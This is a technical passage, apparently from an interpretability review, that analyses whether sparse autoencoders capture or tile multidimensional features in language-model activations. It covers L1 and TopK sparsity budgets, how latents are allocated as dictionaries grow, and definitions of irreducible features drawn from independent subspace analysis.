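For the unit circle with λ = 0.1 and a new atom on the diagonal, ‖c‖₁ is 1.414 and the gain on a qualifying input is 0.00086. Both coordinates exceed 0.1 in magnitude on 87% of the circle, and a quarter of those points have the right signs, so the probability p that an input qualifies is 0.218. The guaranteed mean gain is therefore about 0.0002. The mean loss with the basis alone is 0.1175, so the guaranteed reduction is less than 0.2%. If the actual gain were that small, training could easily miss it.

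The actual gain is much larger than the proof guarantees, because the proof holds the basis outputs fixed. At 45 degrees, keeping those outputs and adding a little of the diagonal atom reduces the loss by 0.0009, while switching the basis atoms off and using only the diagonal atom reduces it by 0.036, from 0.131 to 0.095. The proof also leaves out the opposite quadrant, where the same atom helps with a negative output. When all the codes are free to adjust, the average gain over the circle is 0.0089, which is nearly 50 times the guaranteed gain and 7.6% of the basis's loss. A one-sided atom gains half as much. Replacing basis atoms reduces the loss by an amount proportional to λ, whereas the reduction counted in the proof is proportional to λ².

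The bound is even less informative in higher dimensions. In six dimensions with the same λ, the guarantee for a diagonal atom falls to about 0.00005, largely because six signs have to match. Yet the total possible gain from tiling rises from 0.0225 in the plane to 0.080, the difference between the basis's mean loss of 0.175 and the infinitely fine tiling's 0.095.

An SAE has a fixed number of latents and cannot simply add one, but it can reuse a duplicate. In Theorem 5 of Dalili and Mahdavi, the dictionary holds the basis plus spare copies of basis directions. Rotating one copy towards the diagonal lowers the mean loss, even if the rotation is arbitrarily small, so the original dictionary is not a local minimum. The theorem does not establish where the descent ends, and its setting includes no other features that could use the spare latent.

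### From the best code to a trained SAE

These results compare dictionaries by their best codes, but an SAE computes its code in one pass through a simple encoder. Its loss can't be lower than the best-code loss for the same atoms but can be much higher, so the dictionary with the lower minimum may still do worse in practice. This is probably why the SAEs of Michaud and colleagues soon stopped gaining from extra latents when the points varied in length. With best codes, the penalty would still favour tiling for such points, as it does on a sphere of fixed radius, because a vector's gauge grows in proportion to its length.

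The assumption of a uniform distribution on the sphere matters less. It determines the value of p, but the gain is positive as long as inputs with the right signs and large enough coordinates occur with some probability. If the feature only took values along the basis directions, the extra atom would provide no gain.

The restriction to L1 matters more. The whole argument depends on shrinkage, and TopK does not shrink the outputs it keeps, so a basis with b active latents reconstructs the feature with no residual and no penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore do not claim that TopK training must produce a fragmented dictionary. Under TopK, any pressure to tile has to come from the fixed number of active atoms.

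## Can the sparsity level decide between capture and tiling?

The *budget* is the number of atoms that TopK allows per input. Capture is possible only if the budget is large enough, but this does not show that a well-chosen budget would lead training to the right description.

### What a budget rules out

Suppose an input contains several features, and let B be the sum of the dimensions of their subspaces. For two circles and a one-dimensional feature, B is 5. If the subspaces are independent and each feature's values span its subspace, the activations for this combination of features span B dimensions, and no fixed set of fewer than B atoms can reconstruct them all. If the SAE can use fewer than B atoms per input, it must use different atoms for different values of the same features, or its error will be large.

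With a budget of B or more, a dictionary with one basis per feature reconstructs every activation exactly, but so do many other dictionaries. On the unit circle with two active atoms, for example, any three or more one-sided atoms at equal angles give zero error. Three atoms reach the same loss as a thousand, so a sufficient budget allows capture but doesn't favour it over tiling.

### The capture theorem

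Bhalla and colleagues prove that some dictionaries do guarantee capture. Their theorem concerns a single feature whose values lie in a b-dimensional subspace, after subtraction of a constant offset. It has three conditions:

- Some b atoms of the dictionary span exactly that subspace.
- The dictionary is *incoherent*: the cosine between any two atoms is at most μ in absolute value, with μ < 1/(2b − 1). The limit is 1/3 for a plane and 1/5 for three dimensions.
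- The code rebuilds every value of the feature with an error of at most ε.

Then those b atoms alone rebuild every value to within a constant times ε. The proof compares the code with the exact code that uses only the b atoms. Their reconstructions differ by at most ε. Incoherent atoms cannot cancel each other well, so the coefficients outside the group of b must be small, and dropping them adds little error.

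The proof computes the codes from the trained dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the SAE's own encoder. This method picks the atom best aligned with the activation, refits, and then picks the atom best aligned with the residual. A TopK encoder chooses all its atoms at once, without accounting for what the other chosen atoms already explain. At 5 degrees on the unit circle, for example, the coordinate along v is 0.087. Two unrelated directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09, so if the encoder's directions match its atoms, an atom from an unrelated feature can easily be chosen instead of v.

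The incoherence condition also means that the theorem excludes tiling by assumption. Any b + 1 unit vectors in b dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 1/b, which is above the limit whenever b is 2 or more, so a dictionary that meets the condition has at most b atoms in the feature's subspace. The same limit rules out the one-sided atoms an SAE needs for a feature centred on the origin, since there must be at least b + 1 of them. The theorem shows that a code will use a good basis if the subspace contains no other atoms, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce such a dictionary.

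### Three regimes in synthetic data

Bhalla and colleagues then varied the budget on data with known features. They built 48 manifolds, six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred the manifolds, scaled them to the same average size, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these activations, at nine budgets from 3 to 25.

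The dictionary had enough atoms for capture. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so 252 one-sided atoms in opposite pairs would reconstruct every value.

They measure capture with *restricted R²*, the share of the manifold's variance that the SAE's codes rebuild when only as many atoms are kept as the manifold's subspace has dimensions. This score peaked near a budget of 4. They call the SAEs below the peak shattered, with atoms shared broadly across manifolds, and the SAEs well above it diluted, with many redundant atoms active at each point. They list only one budget below 4, a budget of 3, so there is little evidence for shattering. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about the same work, instead places dilution between shattering and capture. That order is based on how much the atoms are shared between points, which need not match the order of the budgets.

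To map the regimes, they also counted the atoms that fire on at least 10% of a manifold's points. This cutoff can miss a clean tiling. If 512 atoms are divided evenly among the manifolds, each manifold gets about eleven. If only one of those is active at a time, each atom fires on about 9% of the points.

A peak at 4 is hard to reconcile with the dimensions of the manifolds. The manifolds span one to four dimensions each, 2.6 on average, so capturing four active manifolds takes 10.5 atoms on average. A sparsity level of 4 leaves one atom per manifold, which can capture a line segment but nothing of higher dimension.

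The definition of restricted R² may explain this. Because the codes are non-negative and the manifolds are centred, b atoms cannot rebuild a b-dimensional manifold even when the full dictionary does so perfectly. Consider a circle with three one-sided atoms 120 degrees apart. With two active at a time, reconstruction is exact, but keeping only two of the three atoms gives a restricted R² of 0.46. With one active at a time, the SAE misses 29% of the variance, yet the score is 0.47. The score therefore barely changes when the budget becomes large enough for exact reconstruction. Larger budgets also let an SAE spread each manifold over more atoms, which lowers the share that any b of them hold. The score can therefore peak near one active atom per manifold even with little or no real capture.

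Another measurement from the same experiment points to a larger budget. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the pattern of active and inactive atoms and used it to estimate whether each pair tends to fire together or to exclude each other, given the state of all the others. The resulting groups matched the true manifolds most cleanly at budgets of about 8 to 16, a range that includes 10.5. This suggests that each atom specialises in one manifold at roughly the budget the dimensions require. But a tiling made of dedicated atoms would show the same specialisation, so the match is not evidence of capture either.

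### What happens when the budget falls short

Dalili and Mahdavi halved the budget in the synthetic test, and their full results show which features a shortage harms. A feature's atom count is the number of atoms that supply 90% of the SAE's contribution inside that feature's subspace.

| Feature dimension | Atoms, budget 64 | Atoms, budget 32 | Variance explained, budget 64 | Variance explained, budget 32 |
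|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

The four features in each activation need at most 4 × 16 = 64 active atoms, so the larger budget is always enough. If the five dimensions in the table are equally common, an activation needs 33 atoms on average, and a budget of 32 is too small for about half of the inputs. Nearly all of the damage is to the 16-dimensional features, probably because all features have the same average squared length, so those with more dimensions have smaller coordinates, and TopK drops the smallest outputs first.

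The 647 atoms are shared among features, so they are not tiles that each cover one region of a single feature. If the dimensions are equally common, about 51 of the 256 features have 16 dimensions. Giving each its own 647 atoms would take about 33,000 atoms, but the dictionary has only 4,096, so the average atom must serve around eight of these features. The shortage of atoms mixed features together, which the counting argument for a single feature does not predict.

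A block autoencoder with four active blocks of eight coordinates also uses 32 numbers per input. It explained 83% of the variance in the 16-dimensional features and 84% in the 12-dimensional ones, where TopK reached 94%. The shortage remained but was distributed differently across the features.

Surprisingly, the atom counts stayed near two per dimension with the larger budget, even though about half of it was spare on an average input. Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, found dilution when the budget was generous. The difference may come from the size of the dictionary, because an SAE with no spare atoms has little room for dilution, whatever its budget. Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE had slightly fewer than the roughly 4,200 atoms needed to form opposite pairs for all 256 features, while the SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues had about twice as many atoms as they needed.

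### Wrong budgets and mixed features

Mixing also occurs when every feature is a single direction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activations made of known, perpendicular directions. For this data, the right budget is the average number of features present per input. They mostly used BatchTopK, which applies the budget as an average over a batch of inputs, so the budget can be a fraction.

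In the smallest experiment, five features were each present 40% of the time, so the right budget was 2. With that budget, the SAE recovered all five. An SAE started at the correct solution with a budget of 1.8 moved away from it during training. When one feature was correlated with the other four, the latents for those four acquired a component of it with the same sign as the correlation. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

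A larger experiment had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with a budget of 11 recovered them exactly. At a budget of 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent was mixed. A researcher comparing reconstruction error at a budget of 5 would wrongly choose the mixed SAE, because its mean squared error was 2.73, while the correct dictionary's was 4.88.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum when the budget is too low. Suppose two features are present with strengths m₁ and m₂, and only the first one's latent fires. Tilting that latent's atom towards the second feature by a small amount t lowers the squared error by about 2m₁m₂t. On inputs where nothing is missing, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to t², so a small enough tilt always lowers the overall error. The proof covers an SAE without biases and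 implies a positive tilt for any two features that ever occur together. It therefore does not explain the negative components, or why uncorrelated features did not mix.

The proof also does not carry over to a shortage within a multidimensional feature. If only one of the four basis atoms of the unit circle can be active, tilting the atom at u towards v helps on one side of u and hurts equally on the other, so there is no first-order gain. A shortage within an evenly filled circle gives tiles, while a shortage shared between features that occur together can give mixtures. Both can happen at once in a real activation, and we cannot tell from a low budget which one produced a given atom.

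SAEs that finish training with the same budget can still learn different latents. In the 50-feature setting, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE with a budget of 20 and another with a budget of 2, and gradually moved both to the correct 11. The first recovered the features, but the second kept many mixed latents.

### Can one find the right budget without knowing the block sizes?

Capture requires a budget of B, the sum of the active features' dimensions, so calculating B directly means knowing the block sizes. The alternative is to train SAEs at many budgets and look for a sign of the right one.

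Reconstruction error is a poor way to detect the threshold when the dictionary is large. With 32 one-sided atoms on a circle, a single active atom already keeps the largest squared error below 1%, so allowing a second barely improves the fit.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose judging the budget by the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. Mixing adds shared components to many atoms, which raises this average. In their synthetic data, the average was lowest at the correct budget. In the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when the budget fell below about 200, and classifiers that used only a few latents performed best near that point. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had fewer than 100 active latents. They caution that the minimum can be broad, so the measure is more useful for ruling out budgets that are too low than for finding the exact one. In one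 layer of Gemma, a budget of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this measure only for features that are single directions, and it is a weak guide to whether an SAE has captured or tiled a plane. Twelve atoms around a circle have an average absolute cosine of 0.59, compared with 0.33 for the four basis atoms, so the measure favours the basis. But those twelve atoms form only 66 of the more than 500 million pairs in each 32,768-atom dictionary they trained, so their effect on the average is tiny. The measure would also wrongly favour the basis if the features were seven weekdays with fixed directions in a plane, whose atoms average 0.58.

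The best budget also depends on which features the dictionary has room for. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the dictionary to 25 latents for their 50 features, the best budget fell from 11 to about 7.6.

Even if a sweep reliably gave 12 as the number of active atoms, that number would fit four three-dimensional features, six planes or twelve single directions. The correct number also depends on the description. The weekdays need one active atom if they are seven separate features and two if they are a plane, so a researcher has to decide which description is right before the sparsity level has a correct value.

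## When does tiling use up latents that rarer features need?

An SAE has a fixed total number of latents as well as a limit on how many can be active on one input, so a latent that tiles a common feature is not available for a rarer one. If finer tiling keeps lowering the loss, a larger SAE may mostly describe the same common features in more detail. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would happen.

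### Dividing a fixed number of latents

The model assumes that each latent responds to only one feature, that its atom lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces are perpendicular. This is a simplification, because real latents often mix features. Under these assumptions, the loss on an input is the sum of the losses on the features it contains. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and has Nᵢ latents, the mean loss is the sum of pᵢ·L(Nᵢ) over all features. Training then reduces to choosing the Nᵢ, which must add up to the total number of latents, M.

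If every feature were a single fixed vector, one latent would remove nearly all of a feature's loss and a second would not reduce it further, so the best SAE with M latents would learn the M most common features.

For feature manifolds, the model uses two power laws. Frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), where i is the feature's rank, and the loss on each feature falls as Nᵢ^−β. (This β has nothing to do with the encoder's offsets.) The best allocation follows in three steps:

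1. One more latent on feature i lowers the mean loss by about β·pᵢ·Nᵢ^−(1+β). At the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, because otherwise moving a latent would help.
2. Nᵢ is therefore proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β).
3. Let F be the rank at which the formula gives a feature just one latent, so that the SAE finds F features. Then N₁ = F^γ, and M = F^γ · (1 + 2^−γ + … + F^−γ).

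If β is above α, γ is below 1 and the sum in step 3 keeps growing with F. M then comes to about F/(1−γ), so the SAE finds a constant share of features per latent, and the total loss falls as M^−α. If β is below α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. The number of features found then grows only as

F ∝ M^((1+β)/(1+α)),

while the total loss falls as M^−β. As M increases, the number of features per latent goes to zero.

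Here are the results of the formula for α = 0.5:

| β | Features found, 1 million latents | Features found, 100 million latents | Share of the 100 million on the most common feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260,000 | 25 million | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 26,000 | 1.2 million | 19% |
| 0.05 | 7,500 | 190,000 | 34% |

The absolute counts depend on the cutoff at one latent. A feature's first latent usually removes much more loss than the formula allows for, so the true counts would be higher, but they would grow at the same rate.

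Michaud and colleagues adapted the model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which describes how a neural network divides its capacity among clusters of data. They replaced capacity with latents and clusters with features. Brill derives the distribution of cluster sizes from percolation theory, the study of how randomly occupied sites on a lattice join up. The loss on a cluster scales as the capacity given to it raised to the power −c/D, where D is the cluster's intrinsic dimension and c is at least 2 for piecewise-constant approximation and at least 4 for piecewise-linear. Nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters matched the predicted scaling.

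Tiling a single manifold can be enough to use up latents that rarer features need. In a simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common feature had a power-law loss, and all the others were fixed vectors. With β well below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only about 3 million features.

Tiling takes latents from rarer features when another latent on the manifold lowers the loss more than a first latent on a rarer feature would. If the manifold is the most common feature, with frequency 1, and β = 0.05, its Nth latent lowers the loss by 0.05·N^−1.05, while the first latent on feature F lowers it by F^−1.5. With 97 million latents on the manifold, the two gains are equal at an F of about 2.9 million. This allocation lowers the total loss, because raising the manifold's share from 1 million latents to 97 million lowers its loss from 0.50 to 0.40, while the 97 million missing features would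 together lower the total by only about 0.001.

### How slowly does the loss fall on a real tiling?

Whether β can be this small depends on the shape of the feature, so Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on single synthetic manifolds, with λ = 0.1. In their solutions for the unit circle with 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent fires on a shorter arc as the number grows, but adding latents soon stops lowering the loss. For hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, they measured a β of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, so a hundredfold increase in latents lowers the loss by about a fifth.

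That slope should not be extrapolated to 100 million latents, because on a unit sphere their loss (squared error plus λ times the sum of the outputs) cannot fall below λ − λ²/4, or 0.0975, however many atoms there are. The simulation, however, assumes that the manifold's loss falls towards zero. The allocation depends on how fast the loss above that minimum shrinks, and a slope fitted to the total loss understates this rate.

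With the best possible codes, the removable part of the L1 loss on a circle shrinks as 1/N², so its β is effectively 2. If the most common feature in the simulation were a circle with λ = 0.1, the best allocation would give it fewer than 9,000 of the 100 million latents. For a feature that fills a sphere in b dimensions, the same reasoning gives β = 2/(b−1), which agrees with Brill's lowest value of c. At α = 0.5, this is below α only when b is six or more. Even at b = 6, where β = 0.4, the number of features found grows as M^0.93, much faster than the M^0.7 implied by β = 0.05. So tiling circles probably doesn't use up latents that rarer features need, but tiling common features that fill many dimensions can.

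### Why variation in strength may stop the tiling

The loss stopped falling at about 2b latents when the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2. This also happened with JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent outputs its full input once that input passes a threshold. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distance the more realistic case, and they think the early plateau is probably the best argument that manifolds do not cause bad scaling.

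The encoder's threshold probably causes the plateau, though they did not test this interpretation. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that a latent in a plain or JumpReLU SAE fires on a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. To tile a disc, a latent has to fire on a wedge with its tip at the origin, and a single flat boundary cannot form both sides of a wedge narrower than 180 degrees.

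The extra latents also distort the reconstruction. With 12 latents evenly spaced around a circle and a threshold of 0.5·cos 15°, or 0.483, each latent fires over 30 degrees for points of length 0.5. For points of length 2, each fires over 152 degrees, so a point that lies on one atom activates five latents. In a JumpReLU SAE whose encoder directions match its atoms, the five outputs add up to a vector of length 6, three times too long. A threshold high enough to fix this would miss the short points.

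A latent fires over an arc of the same width at every length only if its threshold is zero, and that arc is half the circle. The four basis atoms work this way, which fits the plateau at 2b. Even if lengths differ by only 10%, a latent that fires on any of the shortest points fires over at least 49 degrees among the longest.

Several half-spaces together can enclose a region that one cannot. In synthetic data from *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), where other concepts surrounded the target, the best F1 score for detecting the target (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.405 with one plain latent to 0.887 with seven. But detecting the target this way requires reading the latents jointly, whereas in an SAE each latent adds its own atom to the reconstruction whenever it fires.

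The early plateau may not apply to TopK SAEs, because they have no fixed threshold and Hindupur and colleagues find that their latents separate concepts by angle. Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent was most active at each point in the space around the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. They saw the same contrast, with TopK SAEs dividing that space by angle and L1 SAEs dividing it by linear boundaries.

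### Are real autoencoders in the bad regime?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they don't know the true feature frequencies, which determine α, or the shapes of real features, which determine β. They also don't know what happens when a low-dimensional feature ripples through many other dimensions.

Their attempts to estimate α don't narrow it down much. They sorted the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often each latent fires. The log-log plots had slopes of −0.74 with 16,000 latents and −0.57 with 32,000. From these they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, assuming each latent corresponds to one feature. This appears to be a slip, because frequencies in their model fall as i^−(1+α). These slopes would therefore put α between −0.43 and −0.26, and any positive β would exceed it. However, tiling could also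 produce such shallow slopes. A feature tiled by 1,000 latents, one active at a time, appears in the plot as 1,000 latents that each fire a thousandth as often as the feature does.

They also speculate that α could be borrowed from the rate at which language models improve with size, for which published exponents are 0.07 and 0.34. With β at 0.05, the number of features found would grow as M^0.98 or M^0.78 respectively, so even with these values the problem could be anywhere from almost harmless to fairly serious.

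The directions of the atoms give more direct evidence. If many latents tile one low-dimensional feature, each atom should have a neighbour pointing in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were closer than random directions, but few were extremely close. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, which had 262,000 latents, every one of those neighbours was dead, meaning it did not fire once in over 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, so they wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there before one latent of each pair died. In InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of 7,680 latents had very close neighbours, but these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

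This counts against dense tilings of circles and other small features, but less strongly against the high-dimensional tilings that would use the most latents, because atoms in those tilings need not be so close together. On a sphere in six dimensions, 10,000 well-spaced atoms can be about 22 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.93. Bhalla and colleagues also found that they could not group Llama's latents for colours, weekdays and temperature by the similarity of their atoms, but could group them by how often they fired together.

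In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the geometry of activations affects how real SAEs scale. Using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they estimated the exponent at which each layer's reconstruction error falls as the number of latents grows, with 50 latents active. They then compared this exponent with the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the layer's activations. They measured curvature by how much more variance lies outside the local tangent plane when the neighbourhood grows from 30 points to 200.

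Extra latents helped less in layers with higher dimension and curvature. Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from dimension and curvature together, with an R² of 0.83 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger. The best prediction from depth alone had an R² of −0.29 in the smaller model and 0.18 in the larger.

Dimension and curvature rise together in Gemma, so they also trained TopK SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds in which the two varied independently. Among curved manifolds of seven or more dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. At the largest size, 4,096 latents, curvature explained 51% of the variation in the remaining error, and dimension explained 23%.

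For a single feature, enough atoms can make the reconstruction error as small as we like, however curved the manifold. An atom aimed at a point reconstructs it exactly, and a large enough dictionary has an atom close to every point. Zaher and colleagues therefore can't be right, in this case, that curvature leaves an error that no number of atoms can remove, which they argue because the few active atoms span a flat subspace. They conclude, more carefully, only that the error falls slowly over the dictionary sizes one can train.

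Their fits show that a raw slope can be misleading. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the exponent seemed to drop from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, but it stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 once the fit included an error floor. Most layers have only two SAE sizes, which is too few to estimate a floor. By their estimate, the largest SAEs also received only about a quarter of the training they needed, which also flattens the curves.

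Even an accurately measured exponent would not identify the regime, because the allocation model predicts a power law in both, with exponent α in one and β in the other. A link between the exponent and geometry is not clear evidence that β sets the exponent, because Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of all the activations at a layer, not of any one feature. A layer where more features vary at once would also have a higher intrinsic dimension.

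## When is a multidimensional feature one feature and not several?

The distribution of the activations does not depend on the penalty, budget and dictionary size that researchers choose for an SAE. If researchers isolate the values that a feature takes in a plane, the distribution of those values might show whether the plane holds one two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features that happen to share it. Engels and colleagues proposed a definition based only on this distribution.

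### Independent parts and parts that do not co-occur

Take the inputs on which the feature is active, rotate and shift its coordinates, and divide them into a first part y and a second part y′. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation, shift and division meets one of two conditions:

- **Separable.** The two parts are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. The example that Engels and colleagues give is the latitude and longitude of a place. The two always occur together, but they describe different things.
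- **Mixture.** On some share w of the inputs, with w between 0 and 1, y′ is exactly zero. Part of the distribution then lies flat in a subspace of lower dimension. Their example is the breed of a dog in a one-hot code, which gives each breed its own axis.

A feature that meets neither condition is *irreducible*. Since real activations never meet either condition exactly, two indices measure how close they come. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between y and y′ over all rotations and divisions, where mutual information is the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. The *ε-mixture index* is the largest share of inputs that fits in a narrow flat band:

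M_ε = the maximum, over directions v and offsets c, of the probability that |v·f + c| < ε · RMS(v·f + c),

where f is the feature's value and RMS is the root mean square. A low separability index or a high mixture index suggests that the feature is reducible. For features in a plane, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 rotation angles, estimate the mutual information on a 40-by-40 grid, and find the best band by gradient descent. They used the two indices to rank clusters of SAE latents in GPT-2.

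### Five test distributions

For simple shapes we can calculate both indices directly.

| Distribution | Reducible? | Separability index | Mixture index, ε = 0.1 | Mixture index, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian in a plane | yes, separable | 0 | 8% | 0.8% |
| Uniform disc | no | 0.21 bits | 8% | 0.8% |
| Continuous circle | no | infinite | 22% | 7% |
| Seven even points on a circle | yes, mixture | 1.95 bits | 29% | 29% |
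| One-hot code for seven values (spans six dimensions) | yes, mixture | 0.59 bits | 86% | 86% |

A Gaussian is always separable, because its principal axes are independent. The disc is not, because a point near its right-hand edge must have a height close to zero. But this dependence is weak. In their synthetic tests, Engels and colleagues call features with less than 0.5 bits likely separable, so their practical test would probably split a disc that the definition keeps whole. (The disc's radius and angle are in fact independent, but no rotation of the axes turns x and y into radius and angle.)

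The circle is irreducible by a wide margin on the first index. On the second, it looks more like a mixture than the Gaussian does, because a band just inside the edge contains a long arc of the circle. Engels and colleagues judged one synthetic feature with an index of 17.8% unlikely to be a mixture and another with 25.9% likely to be one. If they used ε = 0.1 there too, the index of a perfect circle falls between those two values.

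Weekdays correspond to the seven-point case. A line through a single point holds a seventh of the distribution, so the feature meets the mixture condition. So does any finite set of points that spans a plane, even a set of a thousand. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so strictly speaking all its multidimensional features are mixtures. The definition is therefore useful only in its softened form, at some chosen ε.

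The definition is also ambiguous. Engels and colleagues explain the mixture condition as meaning that the two parts cannot be active at the same time, which is stronger than their formula. It would require every point to lie on one of two perpendicular lines, or in one of two perpendicular subspaces in higher dimensions. The one-hot code passes this stronger test, but seven evenly spaced points on a circle fail it, since two perpendicular lines can hold at most four of them. So the days of the week are reducible under the formula, which the mixture index follows, but irreducible under the explanation.

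At ε = 0.1 the index is only slightly higher for seven points (29%) than for a continuous circle (22%). At ε = 0.01 the difference is large, but real clusters have some width, and a band narrower than a cluster can't contain all of it. The index also depends on how the network arranges the values. Seven values spread over six dimensions score 86% and the same seven in a plane score 29%, although in both cases the feature takes exactly one of seven values.

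Engels and colleagues looked for values between the weekdays and, in ordinary text, found seven clusters with nothing between them. They then wrote prompts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", which Mistral-7B placed nearer to Sunday and Tuesday respectively. This is decent evidence that the network can use the space between the clusters. But such phrases are rare, so they would barely change either index on ordinary text. A test based on the distribution can miss a continuous representation when few inputs have intermediate values.

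### The tiling is not among the alternatives

Under the definition, a feature is irreducible if smaller perpendicular blocks cannot replace it. For a feature in a plane, the only alternative considered is two perpendicular lines, not an overcomplete tiling such as three atoms at 120 degrees or 32 atoms around the circle. An irreducible feature might therefore still be replaceable by such a tiling.

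The mixture condition excludes tilings of a circle, even though the arcs never co-occur, because it requires a piece that lies exactly flat. If we cut the circle into an upper and a lower half, no input falls in both, but each half still spans the plane. With 32 arcs, each piece is flat to within an error of 10%, so only the requirement of exactness excludes the tiling. The mixture index relaxes that requirement, but it measures how much of the data the best single band contains, whereas the case for a tiling depends on how many narrow pieces it takes to contain all of it. That number is again the covering number, which depends on the error one accepts.

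Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on a uniform circle, which is irreducible by their definition. With ten latents, the SAE tiled the circle, and they remark that there was "no natural/canonical choice" of directions. Rotating the whole tiling by a few degrees gives an equally good one and leaves the plane unchanged.

The restriction to rotations causes a second problem. Suppose two independent features point in directions 60 degrees apart, and each takes values uniformly between −1 and 1. Their sum fills a rhombus, and no rotation makes its coordinates independent. The sum therefore counts as an irreducible two-dimensional feature, even though its two parts are independent. This could easily happen in a network that stores features in superposition, because their directions are not all perpendicular. One remedy is to rescale the plane before rotating, so that the data has equal variance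 in all directions. This makes the two feature directions perpendicular.

### When the finest partition is unique

In the uniform circle, the distribution determines the plane but not the atoms. Signal processing has a theory of when a distribution determines a decomposition. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for independent sources in mixed signals, such as the separate voices in recordings from several microphones. *Independent subspace analysis* (ISA) requires independence between groups of coordinates but allows any dependence within a group. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) looked for subspaces for which the lengths of an image's projections were as independent as possible. These lengths behaved like complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge whatever its exact position. If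 each subspace is treated as a block, the projection's length gives the feature's strength, and its direction gives details such as phase.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer used groups of one fixed size. *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis* (Theis, 2004) showed that a decomposition into independent groups can be unique. *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) then dropped the requirement of a fixed size. It calls a group irreducible if no invertible linear map splits off an independent part of lower dimension. If the data have finite covariance and no independent Gaussian part, there is exactly one decomposition into irreducible groups, apart from their order and the choice of coordinates inside each. That paper only sketched the proof, as did *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*, which says a general proof had been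 an open question until then. *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) proves uniqueness for finite covariance and points out that the data therefore also determine the dimensions of the subspaces.

This result is strong because it doesn't require the block sizes in advance. It works because linear mixing of independent non-Gaussian sources creates measurable dependence. If two independent features are uniform between −1 and 1, their joint distribution is a square, and the coordinates along axes turned by 45 degrees have 0.44 bits of mutual information. Only the original axes bring the mutual information to zero. For two independent Gaussians of equal variance, it is zero at *every* angle, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair of axes. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if two different sums of independent variables are independent of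 each other, any variable that contributes to both must be Gaussian. Theis's general theorem therefore puts all the Gaussian directions into one part, which is unique as a whole but has no preferred axes inside.

Theis also tested three standard ICA algorithms, which look for single directions, on data that combined a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional irreducible part. None of them recovered the original mixing matrix in any of 100 runs, but two of the three still found the right subspaces. Here the data determined the two-dimensional block but not the directions inside it, which came from the algorithm.

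With finite data, exact independence never holds. Theis notes that estimation errors would make an exact method return one block that fills the whole space, so the method needs a threshold below which it treats dependence as zero. The theorem gives unique block sizes for the true distribution, but the sizes found from a sample depend on this threshold, which Theis calls non-trivial to choose.

### Exclusive features and more parts than dimensions

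ISA defines irreducibility by independence alone, with no mixture condition, so it groups features that exclude each other. If twelve atoms tile a circle with one active at a time, knowing that one is active fixes the other eleven at zero, and ISA puts all twelve in one part. It would do the same with twelve mutually exclusive dog-breed atoms, even if they had no circular arrangement.

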